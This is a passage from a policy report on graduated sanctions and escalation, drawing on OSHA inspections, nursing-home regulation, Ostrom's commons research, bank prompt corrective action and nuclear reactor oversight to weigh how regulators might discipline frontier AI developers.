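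Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison group. Within three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen, and the lower estimate does not adjust for this. Even on that estimate, the inspections look worthwhile, because they cost OSHA about $3,400 each, or about $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

OSHA put these workplaces in the lottery because people were getting hurt there, whether or not the employer had broken a rule. Of the studies in this research, this one comes closest to testing hazard-based escalation. However, inspectors also fined employers for any violations they found, and the prospect of a fine may account for some of the benefit. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* cites a study by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward in which EPA inspections that led to a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections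 without a fine had no detectable effect.

Publicizing violations may improve compliance far more efficiently than adding inspections. In 2009 OSHA began to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded an unannounced cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were likely to be similar, apart from the press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. He found that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

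The exact number should be treated with some caution, because the 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40 inspections and the method is most informative about cases close to the cutoff. But the effect was large. In the draft, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. This happened only where labour unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared how their workers would use the news. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect.

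### Detection and trust in nursing homes

Braithwaite's own research on nursing homes raises doubts about how much the sanctions at the top of the pyramid deter. Australia introduced 31 national standards for nursing homes in 1987. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the heads of 410 homes. Each head estimated how likely the government was to find out if the home kept failing six standards, how likely each sanction was if the failures continued for a year, and how severe each sanction would be.

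Braithwaite and Makkai tested whether managers weigh up expected penalties by comparing homes' compliance with what their heads expected. They found partial support for the idea that heads who thought detection likely ran more compliant homes, but neither the expected likelihood nor the expected severity of punishment made a difference. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) used repeated inspections of the 410 homes and again found partial support for an effect of expected detection.

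These results are hard to reconcile with deterrence theory, which should apply well to nursing homes. The homes had about 40 employees on average, and 76% of their heads agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions. However, some heads said that their estimates were wild guesses, which would hide a real effect. The national government also had only three sanctions, all funding cuts, so the study could not show how managers respond to a full range of steps.

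How inspectors treated managers also seems to have mattered. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed inspectors had treated them as trustworthy, which they took as support for starting with persuasion. But inspectors were also more distrustful of homes at risk of giving poor care, so they may have trusted some homes because those homes were already improving.

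*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), from the same research programme, describes inspectors who lost the will to escalate. At an American nursing home, they found rodent droppings, untrained staff and major problems in almost every area of care, and thought that the home probably ought to close. But a lawyer for another home had recently given them such a gruelling time that they could not face a second fight, and they responded feebly. Earlier enforcement had required the inspected home to write goals into residents' care plans, and one of its goals was that a resident would smoke in their room only three days a week. The home had complied with the requirement while ignoring its purpose, a habit that Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism. A frontier developer could do the same with a safety framework by promising only tests that it knows its models will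 pass.

### Why the effect of escalation is hard to isolate

Reviews of the wider research find more support for inspection than for punishment. *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024) examined 35 articles and found mixed results for sanctions and better ones for inspections. Its literature search was not systematic, 34 of the studies covered only Western countries, and a Dutch financial regulator paid for 80% of the project. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory policy, a category separate from laws and punitive sanctions, significantly deterred companies, and that result varied with the type of study.

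CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* reports that a related review of ten studies found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on company offending. All ten studies were cross-sectional, meaning they compared different companies at one point in time. Such comparisons are a poor way to judge escalation, because regulators escalate against the worst firms. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 violate the rules in 60% of inspections, while the rest do so in 5%. The regulator escalates against the 10 and cuts their rate to 40%. Escalation has worked, but a researcher who compares the two groups afterwards will find that the plants under the toughest enforcement break the rules eight times as often as the rest.

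Following the same firms over time can produce the opposite error. If a regulator steps in after a firm has an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever the regulator does. Choosing firms by lottery or an arbitrary cutoff avoids both problems, but researchers have found examples only for single steps such as an inspection or a press release. Braithwaite and colleagues could not run randomised trials of enforcement in nursing homes, even though they could measure compliance there unusually reliably.

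Regulators also rarely follow the pyramid closely enough for anyone to test it. An agency may threaten a penalty and then back down, or impose penalties and never ease off. When the results are poor, defenders of the theory can blame the agency for not following it, and critics can reply that a method few agencies manage to follow is of little use. Nielsen and Parker found that tit for tat hardly occurred, which gives both sides some support.

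### Which findings apply to frontier developers

The finding that applies best to frontier AI is that penalties should rise for firms that leave a problem unfixed. Blundell and colleagues suggest that escalation is useful when imposing penalties is costly for the regulator and when the regulator cannot base them on what compliance costs each firm. Both conditions probably hold for frontier AI. The penalty sizes do not transfer, though, because a fine that persuades a refinery to buy new equipment would be trivial to a company that spends billions on computing. The regulator would have to escalate something the developer cares about more, such as the length of a release delay.

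Company-wide escalation also looks promising, because each developer has several models and many internal projects. If a developer concealed a test result for one model, its overseer could examine the others more closely, including those in internal use. But this policy would be harder to make credible than Texas's scoring rule, which applies to thousands of plants, where few people notice any one case. With only a handful of developers, every escalation could become a political dispute, and each company could afford far more formidable lawyers than the one who wore down the nursing-home inspectors. Regulatory Frontlines' review concludes that escalation probably works better when firms know the regulator will follow through, and that a reputation for softness undermines it.

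Findings about where to send inspectors matter much less. Johnson and colleagues calculate that better targeting could have helped OSHA prevent up to twice as many injuries. Each year, OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover, whereas an AI overseer could keep inspectors at every frontier developer year-round. The overseer would have more trouble recognising a violation. The nursing-home results suggest that the perceived chance of detection matters, but they come from small homes whose heads controlled nearly everything. At a large developer, the chief executive may not know what a research team has skipped.

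The figure of 210 inspections depends on having many similar workplaces nearby, whose managers read the same local newspaper. Frontier developers have few peers and already get a lot of press coverage. Pressure from workers might carry over better, since AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, when the directors had published almost no evidence. Publicity would probably need to include specific, documented facts to have the effect Johnson found.

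There are also too few frontier developers for an overseer to assign enforcement steps at random and learn which ones work. It would have to rely on evidence from other industries, nearly all of which concerns frequent, limited harms. The Texas refinery had several more releases before it upgraded its equipment. A regulator can tolerate repeated releases when each does modest damage, but these studies give no reason to think that gradual escalation would prevent a catastrophe caused by a developer's first serious violation.

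## What does research on shared resources show about graduated sanctions?

Much of the evidence on graduated sanctions comes from studies of farmers, herders and fishers who share a resource and punish one another for overusing it, without day-to-day supervision by a regulator. Frontier developers also govern themselves to some extent by writing many of their own safety rules, so these communities are a useful guide to whether the AI industry could discipline its members.

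A resource is a commons, or common-pool resource, when it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. Suppose ten farmers share a canal, and when one takes an extra hour of water, that farmer gains 5 and each of the other nine loses 1. Every farmer does better by taking the water, whatever the rest do. But if all ten take it, each gains 5, loses 9 and ends up 4 worse off. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) recount in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* that, until the 1980s, many scholars presumed users could not solve this problem themselves and recommended private or government ownership.

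*Governing the Commons*, by the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), describes communities that had managed shared resources successfully, some of them for centuries. She proposed eight design principles that these communities shared. Under the fifth, people who break the rules are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Other users, or officials who answer to the users, impose these sanctions.

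The fifth principle relies on several of the others. Everyone has to know who may use the resource, and most users can help change the rules, so the rules tend to be ones people can follow and enforce. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them. Users can also settle disputes quickly and cheaply, which matters because people can disagree about what even a simple rule requires. If the rule is to send one person to help clean the canal, for example, they may argue about whether a child counts. Ostrom called her list speculative and would not say that any principle was strictly necessary.

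### Water theft in eastern Spain

When Ostrom wrote, farmers around Valencia had been meeting for at least 550 years to agree on rules for their irrigation canals. Rain is scarce there, so in most years the water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer opens his gate when his turn comes and takes what his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next rotation.

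The farmers on each canal elect a syndic to run it, and he appoints ditch-riders to patrol it. The syndic must farm land on that canal, and he can lose his job if he allocates water unfairly. Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court of syndics from seven canals that meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral. It hears cases in public, without lawyers, and decides at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

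Nearby Castellón had a similar system, and its surviving books of fines list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get extra water, and the others harmed somebody in a different way, such as by flooding a road. The rules authorised heavy fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the offender could afford.

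Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or about 25,000 in total, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. If the guards missed three of every four thefts, the true rate would still be only 3.2%. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear only once in that year's book.

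Fines of a few pennies cannot explain such restraint on their own. Ostrom estimated that about a third of the farmers would have encountered a guard over a year, so everyone had regular evidence that the guards were working. The rotation also made cheating easy to see, because the next farmer in line was waiting at his gate for the water.

Lenient fines also avoided the lasting resentment that a harsh penalty would have caused when a usually honest farmer took water out of turn to save his crop. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, studied irrigation communities in southeastern Spain between 1851 and 1948. They too conclude that these communities lasted because they punished water theft flexibly.

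### Closed forests in Japan

Ostrom's Japanese cases draw on Margaret McKean's research in the villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The villagers held forests and mountain meadows in common and took timber, thatch, fodder and firewood from them. The village headman usually chose the day when people could start harvesting each plant. The mountain was closed the rest of the time, so anybody found there was obviously breaking the rules.

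Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. When a detective caught an occasional offender, he settled the matter quietly by demanding cash and sake for his own entertainment. Offenders also lost whatever they had cut and had to pay the village a fine to get their tools and horses back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how willing the offender was to make amends quickly. For the worst offences, the village could ostracise people and finally banish them.

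A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty people on the commons before opening day, including the heads of some leading households. They needed poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the day too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school. They had broken the rule because they believed, perhaps rightly, that it was a mistake, so the village was sensible to enforce it without treating them as thieves.

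### Why a small first penalty can work

An offender who receives a small penalty learns that somebody noticed and that others who break the rule are likely to be caught too. Most users will restrain themselves only if they think others are doing the same. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had applied it to taxpayers. They choose to pay, but they want to know that the state will pursue those who don't. On this account, penalties both deter cheating and reassure users who follow the rules, and even a small penalty can reassure them.

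Small penalties also limit the damage from mistakes. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of formal models, writes the sanction at time *t* as

*S*ₜ = *f*(*D*₀ + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₜ₋₁),

where *D* is 1 for each earlier round in which the user broke the rules and 0 for each round in which he did not, and *f* rises with the total. A village might charge 1 for a first offence, 5 for a second and 25 for a third. Many older models assume instead that a single breach ends cooperation for good. Suppose that nobody ever cheats, but the monitors wrongly report a breach in 2% of rounds. The chance of at least one false report in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so permanent retaliation would probably destroy a group of entirely honest users. Under the village's scale, a false report costs someone 1.

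Graduated sanctions reserve harsher penalties for people who keep offending. Ostrom thought repeat offenders were the real threat to voluntary compliance, since others might start to copy them. But the villages she studied did not need everyone to comply all the time. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was stealing from the commons. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy and because they were confident the problem was temporary. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived.

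### Tests on other communities

Ostrom drew her principles from communities that had lasted, then used the same framework to examine several that had failed. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies that tested the principles on many more communities, and coded 77 cases as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. Most cases lacked information on some of the principles, so each row below covers a different subset of the cases.

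| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 96% | 20% |
| Monitors of any kind | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 76% | 14% |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 74% | 27% |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 65% | 25% |

Graduated sanctions are associated with success, but much less strongly than accountable monitors are. Cox and colleagues describe the support for graduated sanctions as moderate. The comparison does not show that graduated penalties work better than fixed ones, because a community without graduated sanctions may have had fixed penalties or none.

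Graduated sanctions achieve little if they aren't enforced. Cox and colleagues cite research on three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra. All three formally had graduated sanctions, but only the successful one strictly applied them. In Nepal, users hired, paid and supervised the guards of one forest, while the local authorities paid the guards of another. People were taking too much timber only from the second forest.

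As with the studies of regulators, cause is hard to tell from effect. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. Communities that follow one principle may also follow others, so the table does not show the effect of each principle separately. Some critics argue that a community with strong social ties doesn't need sanctions. Some historical research has found that self-governing commoners used few sanctions and kept graduated ones mainly for immediate threats to the resource.

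### Experiments with penalties

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of penalties. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner let participants draw on a shared pool and, in some groups, pay to fine one another. Groups that could fine but not talk lost more to fines and fees than they gained from the extra restraint. Groups that could talk first and choose their own system of penalties did much better. If an industry body began issuing fines before its members had agreed on what counted as a breach, they too might well lose more to penalties than they gained from restraint.

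*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) directly compares graduated sanctions with strict ones, which the field studies do not. Participants punished one another under one type of rule or the other, and some groups chose the type while others had it imposed. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. There was only partial evidence that sanctions worked better when groups chose them, which is mildly encouraging for an outside overseer that has to impose them. However, participants played for laboratory stakes, and none could cause ruinous harm with a single decision.

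People might not match their penalties to the severity of a violation unless a rule requires it. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which passengers saw someone commit a small or a large violation. They felt angrier about the large one and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand, but they confronted the offender directly in about 14% to 15% of cases for both. Private disapproval among AI companies would probably be just as poorly matched to the severity of violations, so an industry that wanted proportionate penalties would need to write them down.

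### When strict punishment does better

Mathematical models give different results for graduated punishment because they rest on different assumptions about who is punishing whom. Iwasa and Lee (2013) give their condition in the title of *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. An invented example shows why differences between people can matter. Suppose that each hour of stolen water costs the neighbours 8. Nine farmers would each gain 2 from an hour, and a tenth, whose crop is dying, would gain 30. A fine of 10 an hour deters the nine and lets the tenth save his crop, which leaves the group 22 better off. A flat fine of 40 deters everyone, and the crop dies. A flat fine of 10, regardless of the amount stolen, would let the tenth farmer empty the canal. According to Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under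 graduated punishment*, Iwasa and Lee's model left out the cost of punishing.

Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, found that strict punishment sometimes does better than graduated punishment. They simulated 2,500 individuals who play in groups of four. Each decides how much to contribute to a common fund and can give up part of their own score to punish the others. A strict punisher imposes the full penalty on anyone who contributes less than a threshold and almost nothing on anyone above it. A graduated punisher reduces the penalty steadily as the contribution rises. Individuals with low scores are more likely to die, and the offspring of others replace them, so successful behaviour spreads.

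Strict punishment produced more cooperation when individuals played with the same neighbours, while graduated punishment produced more when they met partners at random. Neighbours who face the full penalty for falling short soon raise their contributions to meet one another's thresholds. Among strangers, a strict punisher takes the full loss from punishing partners it may never meet again. Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment suits a small, fixed society and graduated punishment a fluid one.

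This result fits poorly with Ostrom's evidence, since the villages she studied were small and fixed but punished gently. It also weakens the case for graduated sanctions among frontier developers, who are few and deal with one another constantly. But the simulated punishers always know exactly how much everyone contributed, so they never penalise an innocent player, and avoiding that harm is one of the main reasons to start with low penalties. The simulated penalties also depend only on the size of a single shortfall. Shimao and Nakamaru left for later research penalties that rise for repeat offenders, as in the Japanese villages.

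Couto and colleagues modelled a danger closer to the one that worries AI overseers, in which all members of a group may lose whatever they have left unless enough of them contribute. Some members also pay a tax to support an institution that fines those who don't contribute. The fine and the tax can be fixed, or they can rise with the number of members who don't contribute. When the risk of disaster was low, groups with a rising fine and tax succeeded more than three times as often as groups with a fixed fine and tax.

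Most of the extra support for the institution came from the rising tax. With a rising fine alone, more members contributed, but few more were willing to pay for enforcement. When the tax fell in quiet periods, members kept the institution going because it cost them little. The fine in this model depends on how close the group is to disaster, not on the offender's record, so it is partly a form of hazard-based escalation. This suggests that an overseer can become stricter as danger grows without waiting for one company to offend repeatedly. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024) also found that graduated sanctions emerged when a simulated planner set the policy for a group.

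### Are frontier developers like villagers?

Like users of a shared resource, frontier developers can harm one another. A serious accident at one company could harm all of them or bring strict new laws on the whole industry, while the company that skipped a safeguard would keep the time and money it saved. There are also few frontier developers, so it is fairly easy to say who belongs to the group, although a new or foreign company could start developing frontier AI without accepting the group's rules.

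Having few members also has a drawback. Castellón's guards imposed more than one fine a day, which made fines routine. An industry with half a dozen members might see only a few proven breaches a year, so each would be a major event and nobody would have much experience of ordinary penalties.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A farmer could watch his neighbour's gate while he waited for water, but a developer cannot see whether a rival has skipped a test or is using a risky model widely inside the company. It may find out from a leak or a new employee, or only after the model's release. A small first penalty works partly because it shows that monitors notice breaches. If they rarely do, developers are more likely to conclude from an occasional light fine that breaches carry little penalty.

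Competitors are also unreliable witnesses. A developer might exaggerate a rival's failing to delay the rival's release, or say nothing because it has skipped the same test. Valencia's farmers also competed for water, so their court questioned both sides in public and excluded the syndic involved in the case from the decision. An AI industry would need an equally neutral way to establish facts, but much of the evidence would be too sensitive to discuss in public.

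The comparison with AI fails most seriously over who suffers from a breach. Stolen water came from other farmers, so the farmers had strong reason to supervise their guards well. The villagers who kept quiet in the 1930s were likewise risking their own forest. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mainly on people who have no say in how developers treat each other, so developers who overlooked one another's skipped tests would be risking other people's safety. Ostrom's principle that monitors should be accountable to the resource's users therefore needs changing before it applies to AI. The monitors should answer to the public or its representatives, not only to developers.

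Cheating could also gain a developer far more than a farmer, since it might win a market worth billions rather than save a crop. Ostrom recognised that some situations allow no tolerance, because the temptation is strong and one breach can do great harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, farmers were so tempted to break the dikes that the village could not trust even its guards. All the adult men patrolled together every night, watching one another, until the emergency ended.

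Shiwa's villagers responded to the danger by changing how they monitored rather than relying on heavier penalties afterward. An AI overseer could similarly place inspectors at a developer while it trains or tests a particularly dangerous model, regardless of the company's past compliance. Graduated sanctions would still suit lesser breaches, such as a late report or an incomplete test record, where an honest mistake is plausible and the overseer has time to see whether the developer corrects it.

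### Can the industry punish its own members?

The nearest thing to a users' association is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its founding aims were to advance safety research, identify good practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI that address social problems. They did not include disciplining members, and the Forum does not appear to have since gained the power to fine members or delay their releases.

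An association can usually expel a member, but expulsion from the Forum would be much milder than banishment from a village. A banished villager lost access to the fodder, fuel and timber his household needed. An expelled developer might lose some shared information and some reputation, but it would keep its models, computers and customers. It might prefer to leave if the others tried to enforce a costly rule. Competitors that agreed to hold back one company's product could also violate competition law.

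An industry body could apply graduated sanctions only if its members signed contracts that admitted outside inspectors and set the penalties in advance. The body would also need to control something that a developer could not easily do without. Japanese villages held an offender's horse and tools until he paid. The Forum holds nothing comparable, but a regulator could suspend a model's release until the developer had repaired a safeguard. A company that supplies computing power could agree to restrict a developer's access on the same terms.

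## How do banking and nuclear supervisors decide when to escalate?

Banking and nuclear supervisors have strong powers that an AI industry body would lack, including the power to close a business, but they have difficulty knowing when to use them. In the United States, both tie many of their steps to measured conditions, so they can escalate when a bank's finances weaken or a reactor becomes riskier, even if nobody has misbehaved. This is largely hazard-based escalation, and both systems have failed in ways that offer lessons.

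### Capital categories for banks

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it paid all its debts. A bank with assets of $100 and debts of $92 has capital of $8, so it can lose $8 and still pay everyone it owes. If it loses more, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has to cover insured depositors, so the FDIC wants supervisors to act while the bank still has some capital.

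Before 1991, US bank supervisors decided for themselves when to act, and they often held back. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases and found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures. GAO called for a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to respond to specific unsafe practices.

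In December 1991, Congress passed a law that requires "prompt corrective action" and ties the required steps mainly to a bank's capital. The law, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, sorts banks into five categories. The table shows two of the ratios regulators used in 2011. The risk-based ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, while the leverage ratio treats all assets alike.

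| Category | Risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same limit on dividends |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth, and needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
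| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The supervisor imposes at least one further measure, such as making the bank sell shares, shrink, stop a risky activity or replace directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used; the test is tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The supervisor closes the bank within 90 days or justifies an alternative |

A bank's worst capital ratio determines its category. A bank with a risk-based ratio of 9% and a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalised, even though its risk-based ratio alone would be adequate.

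An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

The law also allows escalation based on a bank's conduct. A bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan, or to carry it out, faces the measures for significantly undercapitalised banks, whatever its capital ratios. After a hearing, a supervisor can also treat a bank in an unsafe condition as one category lower. But the supervisor cannot use this rule to put a bank in the bottom category, so only a shortage of capital starts the 90-day countdown.

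Supervisors in this system have an intermediate power to order a significantly undercapitalised bank to dismiss executives, long before the bank would be closed. The dismissed executive can petition for reinstatement and normally gets a hearing within 30 days, but has to prove that staying would materially help the bank recover. OpenAI's directors had no comparable procedure for hearing Sam Altman's side after they dismissed him.

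At the end of the 90 days, the supervisor must appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or a conservator if the FDIC agrees. It may take a different action only if the FDIC agrees that this would work better and the supervisor documents why. That permission expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The one exception requires, among other things, that the bank has positive net worth and that the heads of both agencies certify it as viable.

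### Why capital was a late signal

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without triggering prompt corrective action.

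Prompt corrective action does not appear to have made bank failures much cheaper. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had gone through it and 29.1% for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the saving was only one to three percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison leaves out banks that raised more capital to stay above the thresholds, and FDIC officials considered this effect on capital one of the system's main benefits.

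Capital was a late signal because borrowers miss payments before the bank recognises the losses that reduce its capital. At the end of 2007, loans in serious trouble made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO had described capital as a lagging indicator in 1991, before the law passed.

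Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had appeared on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median warning was 631 days. But half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 had faced no enforcement action outside the capital rules until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, as supervisors began to act sooner.

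GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, such as bad loans or heavy lending to a single sector, but early indicators are less certain. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, and that an indicator flags 80% of those banks and 10% of the healthy ones. It will flag 24 banks that will fail and 97 that will not, so about four in five of the flagged banks are healthy. Closing all 121 would be absurd, but it might be reasonable to inspect them or ask each for a plan.

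The regulators still wanted to keep the capital triggers. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, the Fed's director of banking supervision conceded that the triggers did not prevent losses to the fund, but argued that they helped regulators close failing banks promptly and consistently. Regulators also told GAO that the rules helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The triggers are therefore useful for closing banks, but by then most of the damage has been done.

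### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its capital had never fallen low enough to trigger prompt corrective action. The bank served technology companies, and its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits.

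The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a critical review of its own work that April. Its supervisors had found many of the bank's problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of problems it had to fix), about three times as many as similar banks. Six findings from November 2021 concerned how it would meet withdrawals, and three from May 2022 concerned governance and risk management.

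The supervisors were too slow to take stronger action on these findings. In November 2021 they judged the six problems to be fundamental, but they doubted they could lower the bank's rating because they had rated it satisfactory only that July. They first downgraded it in August 2022, then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems. The latest draft was dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

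Some of this delay came from the Fed's own policies. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but they dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Supervisors also had to seek agreement between the regional Reserve Bank and the Fed's Board. The review found no unethical behaviour and could not determine how much each factor had contributed.

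The bank's capital levels gave supervisors almost no warning. In August 2022, they gave its parent company the highest available rating for capital. The rules let the company leave certain unrealised losses on securities out of its regulatory capital, and counting them would have lowered that capital by $1.9 billion in December 2022. Even a better capital measure might not have worked in time, because the 45 days allowed for a plan and 60 days for a ruling are too long when a run lasts two days.

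The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended new guidance that would require supervisors to assess future risks as well as financial indicators. In November 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and documentation. It was also planning to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. The new focus has some merit, since examiners had not treated interest rates as a material risk at Silicon Valley Bank until late 2022. But weak governance was one of the clearest early warnings at the bank, and examiners might now give it less weight.

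The Fed also relaxed its rating rules that month. A large bank's parent company can now receive one "Deficient-1" rating and still count as well managed, which makes it easier for the company to expand. Silicon Valley Bank's parent would have counted as well managed under these rules in August 2022, when it was rated Deficient-1 for governance and satisfactory for capital and liquidity.

### Colour codes for reactors

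The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines many readings because it cannot summarise a reactor's safety in one ratio. Since 2000, it has given a colour to each inspection finding and to performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Where it can calculate the risk, the colour depends on how much a problem adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red more than that.

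The NRC then uses a five-column "action matrix" to decide how closely to supervise the plant. A plant moves to the right across the columns as its readings get worse.

| Column | What puts a plant there | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All readings are green | Routine inspections; the operator fixes minor problems itself |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white readings | An extra inspection to check that the operator has found and fixed the cause |
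| 3. Degraded performance | A yellow reading, or several white ones in the same area of safety | A broader inspection that looks for causes shared by several problems |
| 4. Multiple or repeated degradation | A red reading, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist or affect several areas | A large team inspects the whole plant, and the NRC may order changes |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC is no longer confident that the plant can operate safely | The plant stays shut until the NRC approves a restart |

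Most of these steps increase scrutiny before they restrict the operator, so the NRC can reasonably respond to an uncertain warning. But the matrix depends on inspectors finding a problem and recognising how serious it is.

The last step for a nuclear plant, a shutdown order, is also much less automatic than closing a bank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in 28 years, Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom, after finding control-room staff asleep there in 1987.

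### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC nearly issued another shutdown order, for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Early that year, engineers at a South Carolina plant found dangerous cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. A nozzle that broke loose would let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

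NRC staff prepared a strong case against waiting. On 21 November, William Travers sent the commissioners an order that would have closed the plant by the end of the year (*Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, 2001). The plant had 69 nozzles, and FirstEnergy had viewed 65 of them in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, hid many of the rest. The six other American plants by the same designer had recently examined their nozzles, and all had found cracks and leaks.

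Eight days later, the NRC official responsible for reactors concluded that Davis-Besse could run safely until 16 February if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. The NRC never issued the order. The threat of it may have helped move the shutdown to six weeks before the date FirstEnergy wanted, but the plant still ran almost seven weeks past the NRC's original date.

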